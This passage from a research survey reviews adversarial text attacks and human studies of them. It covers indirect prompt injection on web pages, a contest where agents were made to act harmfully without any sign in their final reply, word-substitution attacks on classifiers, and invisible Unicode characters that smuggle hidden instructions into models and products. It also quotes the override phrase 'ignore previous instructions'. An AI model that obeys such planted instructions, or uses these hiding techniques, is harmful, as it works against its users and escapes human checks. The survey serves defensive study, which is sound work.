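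*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources, and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, and formatting hid many of the rest. The 13 models tested followed the instructions at most 8% of the time.

We cannot tell from these figures whether real attackers write natural-looking instructions. The search relied on 3,963 known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", so it would have missed an instruction worded like ordinary text. Many of the people who wrote the instructions were also not attackers in the usual sense. In the main web sample, site operators had planted 81% of the instructions, and across the whole collection about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's data. An operator writing for a machine may put instructions in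 an undisplayed part of the page simply because it is convenient.

Sometimes an attack's planted text doesn't have to look normal as long as the agent's answer does. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public contest in which an attack had to make an agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply, since users tend to read only that reply. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (about 3%). Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

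### Constraints case by case

The requirement to look normal depends on who sees the text and what the attacker needs from them.

| Case | Who sees the text | What it must still convey | Constraint that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Readers the attacker wants to persuade | The false claim | Valid and non-suspicious |
| Phishing email | The intended victim | A believable request | Valid and non-suspicious |
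| Plagiarised essay | A teacher, after a checker has compared it with other texts | The content of the source | Same meaning, correct grammar and non-suspicious, but not close to the source's wording |
| Spam | The recipient | The advertisement | Content only, though natural writing gets more replies |
| Abusive post | The target and other users | The insult | Content only; visible edits are acceptable |
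| Pirated PDF | Readers who are on the attacker's side | The content of the document | Same meaning |
| Prompt typed into a chatbot | The attacker | Nothing to any other person; the answer must be useful to the attacker | None on how the prompt looks |
| Instruction planted in a document | The agent, and perhaps its user | A command that the agent will follow | Hidden or harmless-looking if someone checks the document; otherwise none |
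| Agent's reply after a planted instruction | The user | An apparently normal result | Non-suspicious reply, whatever the planted text looks like |

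## Whether readers notice altered words and still read the same meaning

A word-swapping attack is meant to change a model's answer without changing a reader's. A program can check the model's answer, but checking how readers understand the new text requires human judges, and few papers used many. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 15 papers that introduced attacks on text. Three used no human judges, and eight used between two and six.

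### Whether the meaning survives

Morris and colleagues tested two word-substitution attacks, TextFooler and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. For each successful attack, ten crowdworkers saw the altered text beside the original, with the differences highlighted. They rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed that an attack should average at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

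Some earlier surveys asked how "similar" the original and altered texts were. This makes the attacks look more successful than they are, because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words. TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Ten of the full sentence's thirteen words stayed the same, but a reader could easily agree with the classifier that the new version is negative.

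The attacks also damaged the grammar. The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were mistakes that people rarely make. Across 3,115 pairs, LanguageTool found "a" or "an" before a plural word 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions, as in "a grates, lanky flick".

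In a separate test, judges read one-sentence film reviews, half of them originals and half altered by TextFooler, without seeing the other version of each. They guessed whether each review was real or computer-altered and were right 69.2% of the time, against 50% for chance. They caught 57.0% of the altered reviews and wrongly flagged 18.6% of the originals.

### Success rates under stricter rules

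Morris and colleagues used human ratings to reset TextFooler's thresholds for word and sentence similarity. They asked people whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9. They then tried sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, where judges agreed on average that the meaning survived. The new version, TFAdjusted, also includes the grammar checker but searches for substitutions the same way as TextFooler.

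| Texts | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The altered reviews also became harder to spot. Judges' accuracy on one-sentence reviews fell from 69.2% to 58.8%.

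Raters were unsure that TextFooler's altered reviews kept their original meaning, so its 93.2% success rate on Yelp does not establish that the classifier fails on nearly every review in ways that a person would not. When the rules for altering reviews produced versions with roughly the same meaning, the same search fooled the same kind of classifier on about one review in nineteen.

Most of the drop comes from the word-similarity threshold. Removing only that threshold from TFAdjusted raised its success rate on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%. Removing only the sentence-similarity threshold raised it to 22.9%, and removing only the grammar checker raised it to 5.8%.

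Looser rules also explain why TextFooler had a higher published success rate than the genetic attack. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same rules and ran them on one-sentence reviews, the genetic search did slightly better. Under TextFooler's rules, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of reviews and TextFooler on 91.1%. Under the strict rules, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler was faster, needing an average of 27 queries to the model under the strict rules, while the genetic search needed over 4,400.

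However, the low success rates leave out some valid attacks, because a similarity threshold rejects some good substitutes along with the bad ones. Preserving the meaning is also a stricter requirement than preserving the label. "The film was dull" and "the film was tasteless" differ in meaning, but both are negative, so a classifier that labels either one positive is wrong.

### Whether the label survives

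Dyrmishi and colleagues measured directly how readers label altered texts. They surveyed 378 adults about more than 3,000 texts from three collections of film and business reviews, with the alterations made by nine attacks that replace words. Each participant first read five original and five altered texts, never two versions of the same one. They labelled each text as positive or negative, rated its clarity, and said whether they thought a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

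| Texts | Readers gave the intended label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA (a faster genetic attack) | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |

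Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class. But people also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.22% of the original texts, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

Results varied widely around the average. For IGA, Kuleshov, TextFooler and FGA, the share of intended labels did not differ significantly from the share for the original texts. For BAE and CLARE, it was close to the 50% that guessing would give. These two attacks and BERT-Attack take their replacements from a language model that proposes words to fill a blank. In "the film was ___", "bad" fits as well as "good", which may explain the lower share of intended labels.

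In the earlier ratings, readers were unsure that TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, but nearly all its altered reviews still read as positive or negative in the same way as the originals. Its high success rates are therefore mostly valid if an attack only has to preserve the label, but badly inflated if it has to preserve the meaning. With BAE and CLARE, the model's new answer may often have been correct.

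None of the attacks produced texts that looked as natural as the originals. Participants were worse at identifying the altered words than at suspecting that a text had been altered. Those who suspected an altered text marked 45.28% of the changed words. When told in another part of the survey how many words to look for, they found 52.38%. Suspicion rose as texts became harder to understand, from 25.5% of the altered texts that participants rated "very clear" to 86.8% of those they rated "not clear".

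LanguageTool was a poor substitute for readers. It found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, but people who saw both versions said the attack had added errors in 40.6%. TFAdjusted added no grammatical errors that LanguageTool detected, but it may have added others.

### Counting the changed words

If limiting how many words an attack can change preserved the correct label, as a small enough ε does for images, readers would give the intended label more often when an attack had changed fewer words.

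Dyrmishi and colleagues grouped altered texts by the share of words changed, in steps of five percentage points up to 40%. They found no significant correlation between the amount of change and whether readers gave the intended label, or how many of the altered words readers found. This suggests that a limit of one word in twenty would not protect the label better than a limit of one in three. This would be expected if the label depends on which word changes, as it does when "now" becomes "not".

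Texts with more changed words did look more suspicious, and their meaning was less clear. An edit limit can therefore help keep a text natural, but it doesn't ensure that the label stays the same, which is the main thing researchers wanted ε to do.

This result calls for caution because the statistical test detects only linear relationships and the attacks decided how many words to change. An attack stops once the model gives a new answer. One change may be enough precisely when that word carries the whole opinion, and then readers would change their answer too. This could hide the harm done by adding further changes to the same text. Still, a defender who sets an edit limit has to deal with the texts that attacks actually produce, and among those a low number of changed words did not predict validity.

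The survey covered only English reviews of at most 50 words, one task (judging sentiment) and attacks that replace words. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried to cover small and large changes evenly, so the averages may not match what each attack usually produces. Readers of longer or more formal texts might respond differently.

### When people choose the words

Perhaps people could pick better words than the programs did. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 crowdworkers to attack a film-review classifier. The workers could replace words but not add or delete them. The screen showed which words influenced the model most and how its answer changed after each round of edits. Each worker had to submit at least 15 rounds per review.

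The crowdworkers changed the model's label on 86% of reviews in a practice task that allowed any replacement. When they had to preserve the meaning and grammar, they succeeded on 48.8% of 170 reviews. Mozes and colleagues ran four programs on the same reviews and had other people rate the sentiment and naturalness of all the results.

| Attacker | Attack success | Successful attacks that kept the sentiment | Average queries per sentiment-preserving success |
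|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 140,956 |

The human attackers changed the sentiment much more often than the programs did, despite instructions to preserve it. Only about 28% of the reviews had a version that the model misclassified and that kept the original sentiment. Among those versions, the human ones were not significantly more or less natural than the programs'. People needed far fewer queries, but they could not have tried thousands of versions by hand, so their success rate might have been higher with more attempts.

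Mozes and colleagues take this as a sign that the task itself is hard, and that allowing only single-word replacements may be too restrictive even for people. They suggest letting attackers rephrase longer passages. They also found that naturalness fell as the share of replaced words rose (r = −0.31), which agrees with the larger survey's finding on suspicion.

BAE kept the sentiment in 82% of these reviews, compared with 55.4% in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. The PSO attack also kept it in 82%, compared with 63.5% in the survey. Length is a likely reason, although the two studies also used different classifiers and rating methods. The reviews in this study were full-length, so a single swapped word left plenty of evidence of the writer's opinion. In one review, TextFooler changed "dullest movies" to "neatest movies", and the raters still gave it the most negative score.

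### Degrees of suspicion

In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024) had readers rate texts on a five-point scale, which lets them express slight doubt in a way that a choice between "real" and "altered" does not. A score of 1 meant the reader was very confident that a person wrote the text and no computer altered it, and a 5 meant the reader was very confident that a computer altered it. The study used one-sentence film reviews and four attacks, one of which makes typing errors. Original reviews averaged 2.05 and altered ones 2.42, both on the human side of the scale.

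Three studies asked about TextFooler's versions of short reviews, and their results depend heavily on how they counted suspicion.

| What counted as suspicion | TextFooler's texts | Originals | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Computer-altered" in a two-way choice (2020) | 57.0% | 18.6% | 38 |
| "Computer-altered" in a two-way choice (2023) | 61.5% | 21.4% | 40 |
| A score of 4 or 5 out of 5 (2024) | 21% | 17% | 4 |
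| Any score above 1 out of 5 (2024) | 65% | 61% | 4 |

Tonni and colleagues note that the last way of counting brings their overall figure closer to the 60% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found, but it also counts most of the originals as suspicious. Neither cut-off reproduces the gap of about 40 points between altered and original texts. One possible reason is that four out of five sentences in each batch were altered, so the annotators saw few genuine ones for comparison. The judgements were also inconsistent. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and they all gave the same score to only 43.

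Expectations had a smaller effect. Another group, told that most of the sentences were altered, gave an average score of 2.60 instead of 2.35, but still rated the originals least suspicious and BAE's texts most suspicious.

Attackers cannot control how suspicious a text looks just by keeping it similar to the original. Tonni and colleagues compared suspicion scores with 11 automatic measures of similarity and found almost no relationship, with the strongest correlation at −0.138. They then trained a model to predict suspicion from human ratings and added it to TextFooler as an extra constraint. In 18 of 23 pairs, most judges thought the new version looked more human than TextFooler's usual one. The test was small and used some of TextFooler's most suspicious texts, but it suggests that attacks can become less noticeable when they are designed to be.

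In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025), the same three researchers looked for the changes that readers find oddest. They showed people TextFooler's texts beside the originals, with the altered words in colour. Readers rated only 17% of film reviews and 10% of customer reviews as "very close" to the original. Changes to names stood out most. One customer wrote about importing goods "from the us and china", and TextFooler replaced "china" with "porcelain". Foreign words and mismatched word forms had no significant effect on the ratings. The paper also says that judges in the 2020 study found 69.2% of TextFooler's reviews suspicious, but that figure is the judges' accuracy on altered and original reviews together.

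### A few altered phrases in a long paper

A change is easier to miss when more unaltered text surrounds it. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied small edits to scientific papers that lead language models to review them more favourably. They gave 31 graduate students an altered paper and a clean one and asked which was altered, allowing "can't tell" as an answer. The students then received a single altered paper, learned which type of attack it contained, and tried to find the altered paragraph.

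| Attack | Type of change | Couldn't tell which paper | Picked the right paper | Found the right paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | Replaces words | 72% | 50% | 8% |
| DeepWordBug | Misspells words | 55% | 62% | 96% |
| TextFooler | Replaces words | 45% | 63% | 26% |
| PuncAttack | Puts punctuation inside words | 41% | 88% | 69% |
| StyleAdv | Rewrites whole sentences | 24% | 73% | 21% |

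The last two columns evidently leave out people who said they couldn't tell, since the figures would otherwise add up to more than 100%. The 50% for BERT-Attack is therefore based on only 28% of the answers. About a third of all answers, including those from people who couldn't tell, correctly identified the paper that TextFooler had altered.

Readers find altered text more easily when they know to look for misspellings. Over half the answers about DeepWordBug were "can't tell", but nearly everyone who chose a paragraph found the right one after learning that the paper contained misspellings. Lin and colleagues point out that a reviewer without this warning might notice a stray character but dismiss it as an ordinary typo.

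### Text that looks odd but stays readable

Some attackers need readers to understand the message but don't care whether it looks normal. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, used human judgements to design an attack for this case. They placed abusive messages inside harmless text and changed the text's appearance so that people would still notice the messages. Readers recognised the abuse more than 86% of the time, while automated moderation systems rarely did.

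The study had 370 participants in two rounds. The first 120 compared pairs of texts and chose the one in which the abuse was easier to recognise. The other 250 saw one text at a time, said whether they could recognise all, some or none of the harmful content, and typed the words they had found. The typed answers proved necessary because some people who said they had recognised everything typed only one or two offensive words, while others who said they had seen only part of the message typed all of it.

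Participants knew that the texts might contain abuse, which could have led them to report it even when they saw none. Yang and colleagues checked this by giving the same warning to 247 people and showing them only harmless texts. This group wrongly reported abuse about 3% of the time, so the warning alone cannot explain the high recognition rate. Someone scrolling past abusive text without a warning might still miss more of it.

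These results fit the ratings of abusive posts altered by ROCKET, the crude attack by Chen and colleagues. Those posts looked strange but kept nearly all their malicious meaning. Altered text can also look fairly natural but no longer fit its original label. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, short reviews altered by BAE were among the less suspicious, and also among the least likely to keep their label.

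### Rewriting by language models

Most of this evidence concerns programs that replace one word at a time, and many of their faults come from that method. A program that looks up a substitute for "china" without considering the rest of the sentence can easily produce "porcelain". A current language model can rewrite the whole sentence and keep it grammatical, so the human studies may underestimate how natural altered text can now be.

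Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, describe a system that uses language models to rewrite claims and tests the rewrites on automated fact-checkers. A rewrite succeeds only if it fools the fact-checker and also passes checks that the central claim is unchanged and the text is grammatical and reads smoothly. Under these rules, rewriting whole sentences fooled modern fact-checkers far more often than swapping words did.

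This is good evidence that attacks no longer depend on clumsy synonyms, but weaker evidence that readers would see the same claim. Fluent writing can hide a change of meaning. "The drug cures the disease" and "the drug may help with the disease" both read well, but a fact-checker should treat them differently. Automatic checks have also disagreed with people. When Tonni and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how suspicious texts seemed, it was better at detecting altered texts than at predicting which ones people would suspect. Newer models may judge more like people, but only a comparison with human readers could confirm that.

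Of the human studies described here, only the one on scientific papers tested rewriting whole sentences. Its StyleAdv attack used an older model that imitates the style of the Bible. Of the students who chose between the two papers, 73% picked the altered one, but only 21% of those who chose a paragraph identified the altered one. A model that matched the academic style might be harder to notice, since biblical phrasing is out of place in a machine-learning paper. Lin and colleagues suggest that imitating the English of non-native writers would also be less noticeable.

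## Text that is altered without looking altered

Morris and colleagues chose their constraints assuming that readers can always tell two different texts apart by comparing them. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that research on attacking chatbots has mostly shared this assumption. It holds for words on a page, but a computer stores text as a series of codes, and two different series can produce exactly the same words on the screen. An attacker can therefore change a model's input without any visible change to the text.

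### From codes to shapes on a screen

Most software uses Unicode, a standard that gives each character a number called a code point. The capital A on an English keyboard is number 65. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of the standard, distinguishes characters from glyphs, the shapes that appear on a screen or paper. To display text, a program reads the code points, carries out any that are instructions, and draws glyphs from a font for the rest.

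Different sequences of codes can produce the same glyphs. A file can store "é" as one code point or as "e" followed by a code for the accent. Letters from different scripts have separate codes even when they look the same, as the Latin A and the Cyrillic А (number 1040) do. Separate codes are useful because letters that look the same as capitals can have different lower-case forms, as the Latin B and its Cyrillic double do. Some characters have no glyph and no width, although they may affect how their neighbours look. The Unicode Consortium's *Default Ignorable Code Points* says that a program drawing text should skip any of these characters it does not support.

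Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, describe four ways to use this gap between codes and glyphs.

| Class | Ordinary use of the codes | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Characters that draw nothing | Controlling how letters join or where a line may break | The original text with extra characters in it |
| Look-alike letters | Writing in different scripts | Words spelled with unfamiliar letters |
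| Reordering codes | Mixing scripts that run in opposite directions, such as English and Arabic | The letters in a different order, plus the codes |
| Deletion codes | Erasing a character, as the backspace key does | The erased characters as well as the rest |

In each case the reader sees the original text or something very close to it, depending on the font and the program. Boucher and colleagues judged visibility by the glyphs in Unifont, a font that covers most of Unicode. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Only 130 stayed invisible in all three, and the paper warns that some of those may be visible in other programs. Deletion codes are the least reliable class because they leave visible traces in most web browsers.

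### The effect of one to five hidden changes

A hidden character can make a tokenizer split a common word into unusual pieces. Some models also replace any character missing from their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token.

Boucher and colleagues tested eight systems, five open-source and three commercial, that translate text, detect toxic comments, judge whether one sentence follows from another, find names or classify emotions. Their attack used only the systems' outputs. It started with 32 random sets of changes and recombined them for up to ten rounds, keeping those that did the most damage. It could make at most five changes to a text, each of which added an invisible character, replaced a character with a look-alike, reordered a pair of characters, or added a letter together with a code that erases it.

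A single change significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable systems, and three were enough to make most of them useless. With five changes:

- The sentence-pair model gave the label the attacker wanted up to 80.0% of the time, compared with about 33% for unaltered text. Hiding the model's probabilities from the attacker lowered the figure only to 79.6%.
- The emotion classifier gave the attacker's label up to 79.2% of the time.
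- Attacks on the name finder succeeded up to 90.2% of the time, though one wrongly labelled token was enough to count as a success.
- The performance of IBM's toxic comment detector fell by up to 75%.

Invisible characters did not affect the last three of these models, but other kinds of hidden change did. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the models' tokenizers discard those characters or that the training data contained them. If the tokenizers discard them, a simple step before the model runs had already removed this class of attack.

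Search engines have the same weakness if they compare codes. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues describe in *Boosting Big Brother* (2023) someone who promotes an unproven drug on social media, spelling its name with hidden changes. A reader who copies the name into a search engine may find only the promoter's websites, because no other site spells it with those codes. In their tests on copies of Wikipedia articles, Google still found most pages altered with two common invisible characters, so it was apparently ignoring those two.

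### Looking the same is not a distance

Write R(x) for the picture that a given program and font draw from a string of codes x. The strings an attacker can use without any visible change are

$$S(x) = \{x' : R(x') = R(x)\}$$

This definition has no ε. Edit distance says almost nothing about which strings belong to the set.

| Change to "The film is now good" | Edit distance in characters | What a reader sees |
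|---|---|---|
| "now" becomes "not" | 1 | The opposite opinion |
| One invisible character added | 1 | No change |
| Each "o" replaced with its Cyrillic look-alike | 3 | No change in most fonts |
| 500 invisible characters added | 500 | No change |

With three invisible characters to choose from, this 20-character sentence has 63 versions with one insertion and 2,079 with two. *Fall of Giants* (2021), an earlier study of the same trick, points out that an attacker can insert any number of these characters, so the number of versions has no upper limit.

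Boucher and colleagues limit the attacker by requiring that a distance not exceed a budget b. This limit has the same form as the one for images but a different purpose. An image attacker has to stay within ε to keep the change small enough, whereas raising b gives a text attacker more power without changing how the text looks.

Looking identical is also an equivalence relation, which closeness is not. If text A looks identical to text B, and B to C, then A looks identical to C, but two pictures that are each within ε of a third can be 2ε apart. Looking identical therefore sorts all strings into separate groups, while norm balls overlap. Coding for the same protein, the test that Kuleshov and colleagues applied to DNA, is another equivalence relation.

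Strings in the same group look identical on screen, so a researcher can safely give them all the original's label, much as with images in a small norm ball. These attacks belong in the first row of Gilmer and colleagues' table, indistinguishable perturbations, which excludes word edits that a reader can see.

Look-alike letters are a less clear case, because some pairs are only similar. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) defines a "skeleton" for each string. To compute it, a program puts the characters in display order, removes invisible ones, and replaces each remaining character with a standard representative of its shape. Two strings count as confusable if their skeletons match. The Consortium considered measuring how similar two characters look, but decided that this would take much more computation and more detailed data. The simpler rule sometimes groups strings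 that people could tell apart, because the first and last characters in a chain of similar shapes can look very different.

### Removing what readers cannot see

Because the groups do not overlap, a defender can choose one string to stand for each group. Let N be a program that turns every string into its group's representative. If x′ looks identical to x, then N(x′) = N(x), and for any classifier f

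$$f(N(x')) = f(N(x))$$

An attacker cannot change the classifier's answer by adding hidden characters, no matter how many. By comparison, certificates for visible edits cover only a few words. The difficult part is building N.

The most direct defence is to render the text as an image and read it back with optical character recognition (OCR) software. Boucher and colleagues tried this on texts that had degraded the output of an English–French translation model, 500 for each class of attack. It stopped every attack that used invisible, reordering or deletion codes, and most of those that used look-alikes. An attacker can't easily fool the OCR software with small pixel changes, because the defender renders the image.

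The defence lowered translation quality on unaltered text by 6.2%, measured by BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. The OCR software sometimes misread ordinary words, even though the researchers had tuned it to the one font they used.

Filtering the character codes directly takes less computation. A program can delete invisible characters, apply the reordering and deletion codes before the model receives the text, and replace look-alikes with common letters. Replacing look-alikes is the hardest step because Unicode has so many characters. Ordinary Unicode normalisation gives "é" a single encoding, but it does not change a Cyrillic А to the Latin A it resembles.

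Filters can also damage legitimate text. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" when it contains a certain invisible character and "names of" when it doesn't. The character has no glyph, but it visibly stops two letters from joining. Deleting a similar character from the Sinhala for "Sri Lanka" spoils the first word. Many emoji also depend on invisible characters to join simpler emoji. The Consortium therefore suggests allowing these characters in names and web addresses only where they are needed, but it acknowledges that its rules still allow some that make no visible difference, as in most of the sequences permitted in Tamil.

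Checks for look-alike text also raise false alarms. A string written entirely in Cyrillic letters can look like "circle". That string may be suspicious in an address ending in ".com" but legitimate in a Russian one. According to the Unicode Consortium, a check for any possible look-alike in another script is likely to flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings.

Software makers could instead change what the screen shows. In *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed that programs draw a missing-character symbol wherever an invisible character serves no purpose. They gave security as the reason and mentioned hidden instructions to AI systems. An ordinary emoji or Persian word would look the same, but a long run of hidden characters would become visible.

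### What current models and products read

Invisible characters can disturb the visible text, and recent attacks also use them to carry hidden messages. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether five language models would follow such messages. Each of 30 trivia questions contained an invisible instruction, written in one of two codes, to give a different answer. Graves counted a model as following the instruction if its reply contained only the hidden answer. In some runs, the model could write and run programs.

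| Model | Followed, without tools | Followed, able to run programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

These averages overstate the danger from a planted web page or email. In three-quarters of the hidden-message tests, the prompt told the model that a message was present, and often how to decode it. Without such hints, models followed at most 1.1% of the instructions when they had no tools, and between 0% and 11% when they could run programs. The high figures show that several models can decode invisible text when told to look for it. An attacker who can influence the model's prompt, for example through a plug-in's description, might be able to supply those hints.

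Each code worked better on a different model. With hints and tools, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in the first code and 48–68% of those in the second, while GPT-5.2 followed almost none in the first and about 70% in the second. Graves suspects that differences in tokenizers or training data explain this. Gao and colleagues also report that invisible characters can get past the safeguards of some openly available chat models.

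A product may remove hidden characters before its model receives them. Microsoft had fixed a flaw involving hidden characters in its Copilot assistant by August 2024, according to Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024). In 2025 tests by the security company FireTail, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove one family of invisible characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable. Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* reports that Google answered FireTail's warning with "no action".

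In a later test, FireTail hid instructions behind emoji (*Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs*, 2026). The instructions worked on Gemini, and on Grok at the second attempt, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's assistant. FireTail has built a detector for such attacks, so it has an interest in the problem, and the results may go out of date because companies can change their filters at any time. But in both tests, some widely used products still let hidden characters through, while others blocked them.

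### Why images have no equivalent clean-up

Displaying text on a screen discards its hidden codes, so a defender can recover the visible text by reading the screen. The same method does not remove an attacker's changes from an image, because the screen displays the changed pixel values, even if nobody notices the difference.

A defender also cannot choose one representative picture for each norm ball, because the balls overlap. Suppose a program gave the same output for any two pictures that differ by at most 8 brightness steps at every pixel. At most 32 such changes can turn a photograph of a panda into a photograph of a gibbon with the same dimensions, since 32 × 8 is more than the full brightness range of 255. The program's output would stay the same after each change, so it would be the same for the panda and the gibbon.

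A program that cleans altered images therefore has to estimate which nearby image is the likely original. The defences in *AMRM-Pure* do this with some success using a generative model, but the model has to learn what real photographs look like and can be wrong. A program can remove an invisible character from an English sentence without having to guess what the original was.
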